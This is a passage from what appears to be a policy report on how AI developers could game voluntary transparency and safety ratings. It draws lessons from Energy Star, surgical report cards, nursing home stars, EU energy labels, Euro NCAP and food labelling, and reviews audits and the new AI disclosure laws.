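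Refrigerator makers respond the same way to Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient products. To earn it, a refrigerator must use a set percentage less electricity than the legal maximum for its type. The percentage was 10% before 2004, 15% until April 2008, and 20% after that. Houde (2022) found in *Bunching with the Stars* that most models either just met the legal limit or exactly met the Energy Star requirement. Few did better than the requirement unless the government had announced a stricter one. Models with the label sold for 1–6% more, and a model that far exceeded the requirement earned the same label as one that barely met it.

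Makers whose refrigerators just meet the Energy Star requirement aren't cheating, since those refrigerators do use less electricity, and their market share grew over time. But Houde argues in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* that a pass-or-fail label can crowd out the best products, because makers gain little by exceeding the requirement.

A tiered AI grade could have the same effect. Suppose a developer has 57 points and the top tier starts at 60. Reaching the tier is worth 40 days of staff time to the developer, and further points are worth nothing. It can choose among these disclosures (the costs are invented):

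| Disclosure | Days of work |
|---|---|
| List the agent protocols the model supports | 1 |
| Name the computing provider | 1 |
| Summarize the feedback users send | 2 |
| Show which safeguard addresses which risk | 10 |
| Test how well the safeguards work and publish the results | 20 |
| Publish code and prompts so that others can repeat the risk tests | 25 |

The developer spends four days earning the three points that take the least work, reaches 60 and stops. If it instead received an exact score and considered each point worth 12 days of work, it would also show which safeguard addresses which risk.

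A rater could require particular safety disclosures for the top tier. If it required the safeguard results, the developer could reach 60 with the least work by publishing those results and the two one-day disclosures. This would take 22 days and still be worthwhile. If the rater required all three safety disclosures, the work would rise to 55 days, and the developer would stay at 57 and publish nothing new. Such a requirement therefore works only if developers value the tier enough to justify the effort of making the required disclosures.

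The Stanford index has no tiers, but the FLI index converts its averages to letter grades. Its two highest scorers in 2026 both narrowly missed a higher grade. Anthropic's 2.66 was 0.04 below a B−, and OpenAI's 2.28 was 0.02 below a C+. If five reviewers graded a domain, OpenAI would have needed only about two of them to raise their grade in that domain by one step. A company would find it hard to aim for such a small gain, though, because the Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights and keeps reviewers' grades confidential.

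### Choosing what gets measured

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, first by hospital and then also by surgeon. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that a surgeon who took difficult cases would not look incompetent. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, explain why surgeons might avoid the sickest patients anyway:

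- A surgeon can see signs of danger that are missing from the state's data, so the adjustment doesn't fully allow for them.
- Good and bad surgeons have similar results with healthy patients. A bad surgeon who treats mostly healthy people is therefore harder to spot.
- Outcomes for very sick patients vary more. A few unlucky deaths could put a surgeon at the bottom of the table, and the damage from that is greater than the benefit of a few lucky survivals.

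In an earlier survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

An invented example shows how this could improve the published figures while more people die. Suppose 1,000 people need surgery. Of these, 800 are fairly healthy and have a 2% chance of dying in surgery. The other 200 are very ill and have a 15% chance of dying with surgery and a 30% chance without it. The state's data don't capture the difference between the two groups.

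| | Surgeons accept everyone | Surgeons refuse half of the very ill |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 | 900 |
| Deaths after surgery | 46 | 31 |
| Published death rate | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Deaths among those refused | 0 | 30 |
| Total deaths | 46 | 61 |

Studies that looked only at patients who had surgery would miss those 30 deaths. Several such studies had concluded that New York's report cards greatly improved care. To avoid this problem, Dranove and colleagues studied elderly heart attack patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to choose which of these patients to admit. The researchers compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere.

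The researchers found that the report cards led to more bypass operations but shifted them towards healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients. One benefit, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, was that teaching hospitals, which may be better at complex cases, treated a larger share of the sicker patients. Overall, the researchers judged that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. This conclusion assumes that nothing else changed heart care in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time.

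AI developers have some influence over which model a rater grades. Companies that wrote reports for the 2025 Stanford index chose their flagship model in consultation with the index team. The team's guidance limits the choice by requiring that a flagship stand out for the resources spent on it, its abilities and its effect on society. Wan and colleagues report no case of a company picking a model because it was easy to document. A company can also avoid a low score by declining to take part, unless the team considers it important enough to grade anyway.

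Rankings of models' abilities provide better evidence of selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to vote between two answers. If the 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A company that published only that score would seem to have made progress.

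A developer can also choose how to calculate a figure. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 gives two figures for training emissions, 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent and zero. The first reflects the electricity grids Meta used, and the second credits Meta for the clean energy it buys. Meta published both, so readers can see the difference. If a rater accepted either figure, another company could publish only the zero.

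### Reporting on oneself

The US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, gives nursing homes one to five stars. It starts with the stars from an on-site inspection. In the period researchers studied, it then adjusted the rating using two sets of figures that homes reported themselves, one on staffing and one on quality of care. A home gained a star for each set that earned five stars and lost a star for each that earned one. A home with three stars from its inspection could therefore reach five if both sets of self-reported figures earned five stars.

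Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, studied 1,219 nursing homes in California from 2009 to 2013. Homes with three stars overall made an average profit of $10.44 per patient per day, compared with $16.88 for homes with five. For a full home with 87 beds, about the average size, the difference is roughly $204,000 a year. Some of that gap may exist because profitable homes can afford better care, but the extra profit still gives managers a strong reason to want more stars.

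Over those years, the share of homes with four or five stars for self-reported quality rose from about 40% to 60%, while the distribution of inspection ratings stayed the same. This difference is weak evidence of inflation because the agency grades inspections on a curve within each state. The share of homes with high inspection ratings therefore can't rise much, even if every home improves.

Other comparisons are more convincing. The correlation between inspection ratings and self-reported ratings in the same year was only about 0.2, and good self-reported figures did not predict a better inspection the following year. Han and colleagues also found that homes with the same inspection rating had similar records on patients' complaints, even if some had gained extra stars from their own figures. Those stars therefore gave families little or no information about complaints.

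The researchers estimated that about 6% of the homes in a suspect group had probably inflated their figures. UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings* reported this as "at least 6 percent of nursing homes", which makes the estimate a minimum and omits that it covered only the suspect group. The estimate comes from a statistical model, and nobody checked it against the homes' records.

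Apple's privacy labels depend even more on self-reporting. Since December 2020, developers have had to list the data their app collects on a label in the App Store, and Apple warns users that it has not verified the information. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared the labels with what the apps did. About a fifth of the apps they studied were labelled as collecting no data. Roughly 80% of those apps contained code from a tracking company, and more than two-thirds contacted a known tracking domain when first opened.

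Some of these labels may have been accurate, because Apple lets developers leave out some kinds of data, and an app may contain tracking code that it never uses. Others may be honest mistakes by developers who don't know what another company's code does inside their app, but they mislead users just as much.

Users may not have noticed the labels anyway. Shikun Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are Apple's App Privacy Labels?* (2022) and found low awareness of the labels. People who read them often found the terms unfamiliar and the layout confusing. The sample is small, but the findings suggest that app developers had little incentive to make their labels accurate.

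### What AI raters can't check

Outsiders checked the privacy labels by running the apps and watching where they sent data. They can also check a few answers in the Stanford index directly, such as whether anyone can download a model's weights. They have to rely on what the company reports for others, including the model's cost, the energy used in training and how the company organizes its staff.

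Some answers are too vague to be proven false. Google says its releases "may start with testing internally", then go to trusted testers and then to a small group of users, "as appropriate". This statement would still be true if Google skipped all these steps for its next model. The Future of Life Institute sees a related problem in public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

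A company can also earn points for information it doesn't have by naming the company that holds it. The Stanford team generally awards the point if a contract forbids disclosure, provided the developer is clear about the obligation. These rules are fair to a small developer that rents its computers, but they mean a developer could sign a confidentiality clause and keep the information secret without losing points.

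The scores for usage data suggest how much this kind of rule can matter. IBM and Writer said they lack important information about how customers use their models, because other businesses run the products built on them. Even so, Writer earned all five points and IBM earned four. Anthropic, which has published findings from a million conversations with its chatbot and a study of the work people do with it, earned three. Writer and IBM were honest about what they didn't know, but a reader would probably assume that the highest-scoring company had told the public the most.

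There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer lying to a rater. But people discovered the doubtful claims by nursing homes and apps only by comparing them with other evidence, and few have tried this with AI developers' answers.

### Learning from a template

IBM, the top scorer in 2025, closely followed the sample answers that the Stanford team first supplied that year. This could be gaming, or it could be what the team hoped for when it wrote the samples.

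One way to tell whether a company has legitimately learned from a sample answer is to remove everything it could have copied and see what is left. IBM copied the layout for its risk scores for seven kinds of harm and for its breakdown of the model's cost, but it could not have copied the facts, which it supplied itself. This is legitimate learning, and the shared layout makes IBM's answers easier to compare with other companies'.

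An answer that repeats the sample's wording and adds nothing specific to the company would be box-ticking. A rater could check for this by asking whether the answer would be equally true of a competitor. A company that says only that it "tests its models for serious risks before release" would fail this check, while one that lists its tests, dates and results would pass.

But a specific answer can still be the wrong one. IBM, for example, gave risk scores for an older version of the model than the one the team was grading. IBM may have had good reason to think the newer version would perform similarly, but readers need the newer version's own results to know how safe it is. A good template makes this kind of mismatch easy to miss, because the answer has everything a scorer expects to see.

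Wan and colleagues say that the samples made disclosures more standardized and more relevant to what each indicator requires. Answers also got longer, largely because the team urged companies to write complete answers instead of linking to documents such as privacy policies. Complete answers help readers but favor companies with the staff to write them.

### Pressure on the rater

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked about 190 economies on how easy their rules made it to start a company, get a building permit or enforce a contract. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that governments changed their rules in response to being ranked. India coordinated an effort to improve its rank and rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The ranking measured India's rules only in Delhi and Mumbai, so the government could move up quickly by concentrating on those two cities.

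That influence also gave governments a reason to pressure the people who produced the ranking. The World Bank paused the report in August 2020 after finding irregularities in its data, and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reported in 2021 that China had been about to fall to 85th place in the 2018 edition, and that senior officials then pressed staff to look for changes that would raise its rank. The published edition placed China 78th, the same as the year before. At the time, the Bank was negotiating with its member governments, including China's, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, disputed the findings about her role.

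The firm also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition, which helped the country replace Jordan as the most improved. The Bank sold advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia's, on carrying out the kind of reforms it then ranked. It ended Doing Business in September 2021.

AI raters face weaker versions of the same pressures:

| Rater | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|
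| Stanford index | The Stanford institutes that house it have partnerships with Google and IBM |
| Stanford index | Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which sells access to models with open weights, some of them from companies in the index |
| Stanford index | Rishi Bommasani helped write the EU's code of practice for AI developers, and the 2025 edition compares companies that signed it with those that did not |
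| FLI index | The institute campaigns on AI policy and grades companies partly on their positions |
| FLI index | Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million for research grants in 2015 |
| SaferAI | It helped write the safety framework of G42, a company it rated |

Wan and colleagues disclose the three connections in the Stanford rows, along with team members' past jobs and internships at Google, Meta and Microsoft. They say the partnerships did not affect the scores. They name no funder for the index in their acknowledgments. The disclosure is unusually thorough, but it covers some ties only in general terms. Yoav Shoham, one of AI21's two contacts for the index, also co-wrote Stanford's *AI Index 2025*. Nestor Maslej, the lead author of that report, is on the transparency index team.

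There is no sign that any of these ties changed a grade. Google, a Stanford partner, scored 41. AI21 gained more than any other company after seeing its draft score, but it did so by sending in more information. xAI got an F from the institute that Musk once supported. A skeptic would examine IBM first, since it is a partner and has the highest score ever. But its answers are public, so anyone can compare them with the criteria and challenge a point.

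Publishing the answers is probably the best protection the Stanford index has. Doing Business also published its data and methods, but outsiders couldn't see the discussions in which staff changed the figures. The Stanford team holds long private discussions with companies about their draft scores, and it doesn't say how often it refused a company's request. If the team published a log of every change and the reason for it, readers could tell which changes corrected errors and which were concessions to companies.

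The FLI index is less open to pressure from companies, because they don't negotiate over their grades. The institute also doesn't depend on AI developers for money, since most of its funding comes from a large gift of cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made in 2021. Its conflicts of interest come more from its cause than from its funding. The index grades companies on how they engage with AI regulation, and its reviewers include Sneha Revanur, who leads Encode, a youth group that campaigns for such regulation. A company that opposes a bill for good reasons might doubt that it will be graded fairly.

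### Do audits work?

Random checks are the most obvious remedy for false reports, and there is good evidence for them in other fields. In an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads, Benjamin Olken told some villages that government auditors would definitely check their accounts, when the usual chance was about 4%. He reports in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) that guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points.

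Nursing homes are a closer parallel. Medicare's agency later replaced the homes' own staffing reports with payroll records, which are harder to falsify. When Kaiser Health News compared the two in 2018, seven in ten homes had fewer staff than they had reported, and the average decrease was 12%. Fordham University's *Xu Han, PhD, Assistant Professor of Information, Technology, and Operations* credits Han's research with inspiring the agency to make self-reported data more accurate. But the agency had begun announcing such changes in late 2014, two years before Brookings published Han's study.

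Who pays the auditor also matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution, and those firms often reported that plants over the legal limit were just within it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

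AI developers still usually choose their own outside testers, as the factories did. A rater could instead collect a fee from every company, assign the auditors itself and have a second team repeat some of their work. The auditors would need access to internal records, which developers are unlikely to grant for a grade. Auditors could start with a few claims that are easy to confirm, such as whether a safety test took place before the model's release and whether the published results match the test logs.

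A covert test can show whether a rater checks anything. In 2010, US government investigators applied for the Energy Star label for 20 products that did not exist and obtained it for 15, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock. Until then, according to Houde, a manufacturer could get the label just by sending in a list of products that met the requirement. The government then introduced independent testing, which manufacturers opposed as an unnecessary burden.

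Raters could also keep their criteria secret so that companies could not prepare answers to fit them. This might reduce box-ticking, but it would also stop companies from learning what good disclosure looks like, which is one of the better-supported benefits of the Stanford index. It would also give companies more reason to call a low grade arbitrary. As a compromise, raters could publish all the criteria but not which answers they will check in detail. There is little evidence on how well secret criteria work for disclosure grades, because hardly anyone has used them.

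Penalties for false statements can make up for a low rate of checking. Suppose a false answer earns one point and the rater checks a share *q* of all answers. If the rater catches a false answer, the company doesn't get the point and loses a further *F* points. Lying doesn't pay on average if

*qF* > 1 − *q*, so *F* > (1 − *q*)/*q*

If the rater checks one answer in ten, the penalty for a false answer must be more than nine points. Checking that share of the 2025 Stanford index would mean 130 checks across 13 companies. Only taking back the point, as a rater might do after finding a mistake, would leave a dishonest company well ahead. But a penalty of more than nine points would be harsh for an honest error, so the rater would have to give companies a chance to correct their answers first.

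Strict checks might also drive companies away. Most of the companies that the Stanford team approached in 2025 did not write a report, even though nobody was going to audit their answers. The government could make nursing homes and factories accept the audits, but an AI developer that dislikes a rater's audit can refuse to take part.

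## Do standards rise or slip over time?

A rater that publishes new editions has to decide each time whether to ask the same questions again. If it keeps raising its criteria, so that an unchanged performance earns a lower grade, it is ratcheting. (A ratchet is a mechanism that turns in only one direction.)

Economists use the same word for a problem that rising targets can cause. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyzes planners who base future targets partly on current results. A manager must then weigh the reward for doing well now against harder targets later, and may hold back. Suppose a factory earns a bonus of $10 for each ton above its target, and planners then permanently raise the target by half of the excess. An extra ton earns $10 this year but reduces the bonus by $5 in every later year, so a manager who expects to stay for more than two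 further years does better not to produce it.

An AI developer could hold back for similar reasons, since a company that publishes its energy use once can expect to be asked again. But an index applies the same criteria to every developer, so one that stays silent may face harder questions anyway because a rival answered. Competition may weaken the ratchet effect further. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment on pay and output in which the effect was substantial without competition in the labor market and almost disappeared with it.

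The ratchet effect is hard to detect outside the laboratory. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that the tests used in earlier research could indicate the effect where it didn't exist. There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer withholding information to keep a rater's future criteria low.

### How the EU energy label ran out of letters

The European Union has graded household appliances from A to G since 1995. As refrigerators improved, the EU added A+ and A++ above A, and in 2010 it extended the scale to A+++. *Revising EU energy label* describes the 2010 extension as a last-minute decision that consumer and environmental groups criticized and that did not satisfy industry either.

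After 2014, minimum efficiency rules kept new refrigerators rated below A+ off the market, so A+ became the lowest grade a new refrigerator could have. Every new refrigerator had a green grade, though the old label still showed classes down to D. According to CORDIS's *Boosting uptake of new energy labels for more sustainable living*, consumers wrongly took A+ for a top rating, and manufacturers had little reason to release better models because so many were already in the upper classes.

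Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012), in *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco-labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice*, tested the extra classes before they came into use by asking German consumers to choose between televisions. Energy efficiency mattered less to people who saw the longer scale than to those who saw A to G. Each group had fewer than 100 people, and Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021), in *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*, caution that participants may have reacted partly to an unfamiliar label. Faure and colleagues also cite evidence that the longer scale and the stricter minimum standards together raised the market share of appliances rated A+ or better, though this evidence doesn't separate the two effects.

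The EU eventually started again. The European Union's 2017 regulation brought back a plain A-to-G scale and tried to stop it from filling up:

- Officials should expect no product to reach class A when a new label starts.
- They should expect it to take at least ten years for most models to reach class A.
- They must review the label if 30% of units sold are in class A, or 50% are in A and B, and the technology can still improve.
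- If sales haven't reached either level after eight years, they must find out what has held products back.

The new energy labels reached shops in March 2021. *How Effective are Energy Labels?* (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025) notes that a refrigerator rated A+++ could be regraded anywhere from B to F. The calculation method had also changed, so no simple table could convert old grades into new ones.

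Faure and colleagues had tested the reset in 2018, in an online experiment with 1,099 people in Germany. Participants imagined that their refrigerator had broken down and chose a new one from six pairs. One group saw the old label, another the new one, and a third both. The new label made people value the top-rated refrigerators more than the old label did, but only when it was shown alone.

Sales data suggest that the reset had a smaller effect. Doganoglu and colleagues studied refrigerators sold in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland. Adjusted for size and features, the refrigerators' energy use fell by 3.3% to 4.2% between March 2021 and December 2022. The researchers don't attribute this to the label, and stricter minimum standards took effect on the same day as the new label. To isolate the effect on shoppers' choices, they simulated putting the new labels on the refrigerators on sale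 in February 2021. In the simulation, energy use fell by 0.7% in France, 2.2% in Germany, and between those amounts in Belgium and Poland. The simulation leaves out any better models that manufacturers designed because of the new scale.

The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) found that 90% of registered washing machine models had reached class A on the new scale within six years, while a quarter of electronic displays were still in class G. The Commission had reset only six of the 15 labels by then, and the first resets took four to five years each. Officials badly misjudged how quickly washing machines would reach the top class, so a rater of AI developers shouldn't expect its criteria to last a decade.

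The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let shops sell products with the old label for 12 months after a reset. This would give retailers more time than the 14 working days they now have to change the labels on display. But a shopper could then find an old A+++ beside a new C and pick the A+++, even if the C used less electricity.

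### New tests behind the same five stars

Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and rates their safety, has kept its scale of zero to five stars but changed what each star requires. It now tightens its criteria every three years and dates each rating. Under its *Application of Star Rating* (2025), a rating lasts for the rest of the three-year period in which the car was tested plus the next two periods, or six to nine years in total. New cars of that model then become "unrated", while cars built earlier keep their stars.

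A car can lose its safety rating while it is still on sale. The Range Rover earned five stars in 2012 but lost its rating in January 2019, according to The Car Expert's *How to understand Euro NCAP car safety ratings*.

Star ratings from different years are a poor guide to which car is safer. Auto Express' *Updated safety tests confuse the millions of people who buy used cars* compared a new one-star Dacia Jogger with a used 2015 Kia Sorento that cost about the same and had earned five stars. The stars didn't show how the two compared, and the magazine asked for a way to compare old and new ratings. Even for ratings from the same year, Euro NCAP advises comparing only cars of similar size and weight.

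Some carmakers have kept up with the tougher tests. Euro NCAP's 2026 overhaul was its biggest in more than a decade, yet The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* reports that the first two cars tested, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both earned five stars. Two cars are too few to show how the whole industry will respond, and Dacia was willing to sell the Jogger with one star.

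Carmakers also get plenty of notice. *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness* explains that Euro NCAP sets out major changes in a roadmap every five years. Under one roadmap, cars would need technology that monitors the driver directly to get full marks in one area from 2023. Manufacturers could therefore include it in their designs from the start.

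### What a rater risks by raising its criteria

If a rater keeps the same criteria, companies learn which answers score well. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the 2025 Stanford indicators, and its competitors can read the answers that earned that score. Further editions with the same questions would probably produce higher scores and more box-ticking.

Raising the criteria makes scores harder to compare over time and can embarrass companies whose practices haven't gotten worse. If a developer's score falls from 60 to 45 because the questions got harder, the press may still report that it has become more secretive. Its staff will then find it harder to persuade their managers to take part again.

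Tougher criteria could raise the average among participating developers and still leave the public knowing less. In an invented example, ten developers each disclose 40 useful facts under the old criteria. Under the new ones, those that take part disclose 50, and those that drop out disclose 15. If three drop out, the total falls from 400 facts to 395.

| | Old criteria | New criteria, nobody leaves | New criteria, three leave |
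|---|---|---|---|
| Developers taking part | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Average facts per participant | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Facts from those that left | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Total facts disclosed | 400 | 500 | 395 |

In the last column, the rater could report a 25% improvement among participants even though the total fell slightly. With these numbers, the tougher criteria are worthwhile if no more than two developers leave.

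Participation in the Stanford index fell when its criteria changed in 2025, but the new criteria may not be why. Wan and colleagues report no company citing them as a reason for refusing, although a company that says it is too busy may mean that the questions have become too much work.

### Telling a harder test from worse behavior

A rater can change most of its questions and still measure progress if it keeps some of them the same. Suppose the same companies average 60 points in one edition and 45 in the next. Their results on the unchanged indicators give an estimate of how much of the 15-point fall came from the companies:

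| Share of unchanged indicators satisfied | Change due to companies | Change due to harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 65% | +5 | −20 |
| 60%, then 60% | 0 | −15 |
| 60%, then 55% | −5 | −10 |
| 60%, then 45% | −15 | 0 |

In the first row, companies became more open even though their average score fell by 15 points.

The method assumes that the unchanged indicators are typical of the whole index and that the rater marks them as strictly as before. It also needs enough unchanged indicators. The 2025 Stanford index kept nine, so changing one answer moves a company's result on them by 11 percentage points.

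Averaging across companies reduces the effect of chance, but not enough. Nine companies were in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, which gives 81 pairs of answers. Suppose each answer has a 20% chance of changing, is equally likely to get better or worse, and changes independently of the others. Chance alone would then typically move the average by about five percentage points. With 40 unchanged indicators instead of nine, that would fall to about 2.4. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because a company that becomes more secretive tends to change several answers at once.

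Wan and colleagues describe the groups of indicators on accountability and on monitoring after release as completely new, so the nine unchanged indicators also can't show whether companies became more open about whistleblowers or safety incidents.

A rater with 100 indicators could replace a third of them in each edition. Each edition would then share about 67 indicators with the previous one and about 33 with the one before that. Companies could still prepare answers for the indicators that remained, but no indicator would last more than three editions.

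### Fixed standards and grading on a curve

A rater can avoid resetting its scale by grading on a curve, as the AI Energy Score does when it gives five stars to the most efficient models tested on a task. Lazear and Rosen (1981) analyzed similar pay schemes, in which the reward depends on a worker's rank and not on the size of the worker's lead. When models are graded on a curve, they cannot all earn the top grade, however much they improve, and a question that is equally hard for everyone does not change the ranking.

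Grading on a curve hides changes that all the companies share. If three developers' scores fall from 80, 60 and 40 to 60, 40 and 20, their ranks stay the same. This matters for AI safety because leading developers have weakened some promises, including their pledges to pause, at around the same time.

Grading on a curve also lowers some developers' grades when lower-scoring ones leave. Suppose ten developers take part and the lowest three get a C. If those three quit, the next three drop to a C without having changed anything, and now have the same reason to quit.

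Fixed standards suit safety better than relative ones, since the public needs to know whether any developer's precautions are good enough. A rater can also publish a ranking beside the grade.

### Grades for models that change within months

An AI developer can replace its flagship model before a rater has finished grading it, whereas a car design may stay on sale for six years. An AI grade should therefore name the model and the date, and expire when the developer releases a successor, unless the developer confirms that the same policies and tests cover the new model. Euro NCAP similarly requires carmakers to confirm every year that a rated car is unchanged or still meets the criteria, and can suspend the rating if they don't.

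Indicators should expire at different speeds. A rater might divide them like this:

| Subject | What changes | What the rater could do |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release; protection for whistleblowers | Little from one model to the next | Keep the wording and use it to link editions |
| Results of risk tests | The risks that matter and the tests for them | Keep the question but update the list of risks |
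| Agent protocols (standards that let AI agents work with other software) | The technology itself | Drop the question after one edition unless there is a reason to renew it |
| Terms of use | Nothing, since every company graded in 2025 published them | Require them for a grade but give no point |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | Nothing, since no company adequately disclosed it | Keep the question and ask companies what prevents an answer |

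How much notice developers need depends on what the rater wants them to do. A company can publish an existing policy in a few weeks, but it can't run pre-release tests on a model that is already out. For the 2025 Stanford index, the team designed the indicators between January and March, had outsiders review them in March and April, and contacted companies in late April. The companies then wrote about models they had already chosen as their flagships. They could respond to the new criteria by disclosing tests they had already run, but it was too late to run new ones before releasing those models.

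Six months' notice for questions about testing seems a reasonable minimum, though nobody has shown what period works best. If a serious new risk appears, a rater could ask about it immediately, publish the answers and start awarding points in the next edition.

**Refusing to take part** should not lower a grade by itself. A company with good safety practices may refuse because it dislikes the rater, so penalizing refusal would make the grade a worse measure of both safety and disclosure. But refusing should not protect a company from a low grade, as it may have done for some of the ten companies that Stanford contacted in 2025 but did not grade.

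A rater could instead choose in advance which developers are important enough to grade, for example by how many people use their models, and score them all from public information. A company would earn no points for facts the rater couldn't find, whether or not it took part. If the rater lacked the staff to grade a company that refused, it could still list the company in the table as "declined, not rated". Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia would then have appeared in the 2025 results.

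## Do legal duties achieve what voluntary grades do not?

A law can apply to developers that would never respond to a rater. Food labels give some idea of how much difference a legal duty makes, because some governments made them compulsory and others left them optional.

Australia and New Zealand introduced the Health Star Rating in 2014. It gives packaged food between half a star and five stars, and manufacturers decide whether to display it. *The impact of voluntary front-of-pack nutrition labelling on packaged food reformulation* (Laxman Bablani and colleagues, 2020) followed nearly 59,000 products in Auckland and Sydney supermarkets. Manufacturers displayed the rating on more than 35% of products that qualified for four stars or more, but on less than 15% of those that qualified for two or fewer.

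Products that adopted the stars improved slightly more than products that didn't. Sodium fell by 4.0% in New Zealand and 1.4% in Australia. Sugar fell by 2.3% in New Zealand, but the fall in Australia was too small to distinguish from chance. Saturated fat did not change. The least healthy products improved most when they carried the label, but they were the least likely to carry it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all products are healthy and the rest unhealthy, and a label leads makers to cut sugar by 1% in a healthy product and 4% in an unhealthy one. If 35% of the healthy products and 15% of the unhealthy ones carry labels, sugar falls by about 0.5% on average. If all of them carry labels, it falls by 2.5%, even though the label has the same effect on each product that carries it.

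The two governments set a target of stars on 70% of eligible products by November 2025, and manufacturers fell well short of it.

### Warning labels in Chile

Chile made food labels compulsory in June 2016. Food high in sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat must carry a black octagon for each of these it is high in. The government later tightened the limits twice, lowering the sugar limit for solid food from 22.5 grams per 100 grams to 15 and then 10. Marcela Reyes and colleagues (2020) found that the share of products over at least one of the initial limits fell from 51% to 44% soon after the law took effect.

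*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Nano Barahona, Cristóbal Otero and Sebastián Otero, 2023) studied the sugar and calorie warnings. Shoppers moved from products with warnings to products without them, mostly where they had wrongly believed a product was healthy. Manufacturers changed many recipes, and products clustered just below the cut-offs, as refrigerators did with Energy Star. Barahona, Otero and Otero estimate that the recipe changes added to the benefit consumers got from the labels.

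Besides requiring warning labels, Chile's law banned schools from selling products that carried them and restricted advertising those products to children. A maker that got a product below the limit could therefore win back customers as well as remove the warning. Some of the change in recipes may be due to these restrictions rather than the labels.

Research overall supports compulsory labels less strongly than the contrast between Chile and Australia suggests. Siyi Shangguan and colleagues (2019) pooled 60 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* and found no significant difference between voluntary and compulsory labels. Labeling reduced the sodium in products by 8.9% and artificial trans fat by 64.3%, but the sodium estimate comes from only four studies and the trans fat estimate from only three. They found no significant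 effect on calories or saturated fat in products.

These findings are consistent if making a label compulsory mainly changes which products carry it. A voluntary label may affect the products that carry it about as much as a compulsory one would, but many of the products that most need to change don't carry it. The Stanford index has the same problem with the 16 companies that did not write a report in 2025.

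### What the laws require

In December 2026, legal duties on the largest AI developers were in force in the European Union and California. New York's duties begin on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's start in stages from the same date.

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models (roughly, foundation models) since August 2, 2025. Every developer must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's template asks for the names of large public datasets and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content scraped, though smaller companies can list fewer domains. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

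The Act's voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. A company that signs the safety chapter must give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, but it has to publish summaries of them only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A company can therefore comply fully while telling the public very little about safety.

The American laws require developers to publish more. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public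 Act 0538*, which began as SB 315, take the same approach.

| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request; serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | Attorney general can sue; no routine audit | $1 million per violation |
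| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | New office in the financial regulator; attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus an audit report with redactions | As in New York | Outside auditor every year; attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

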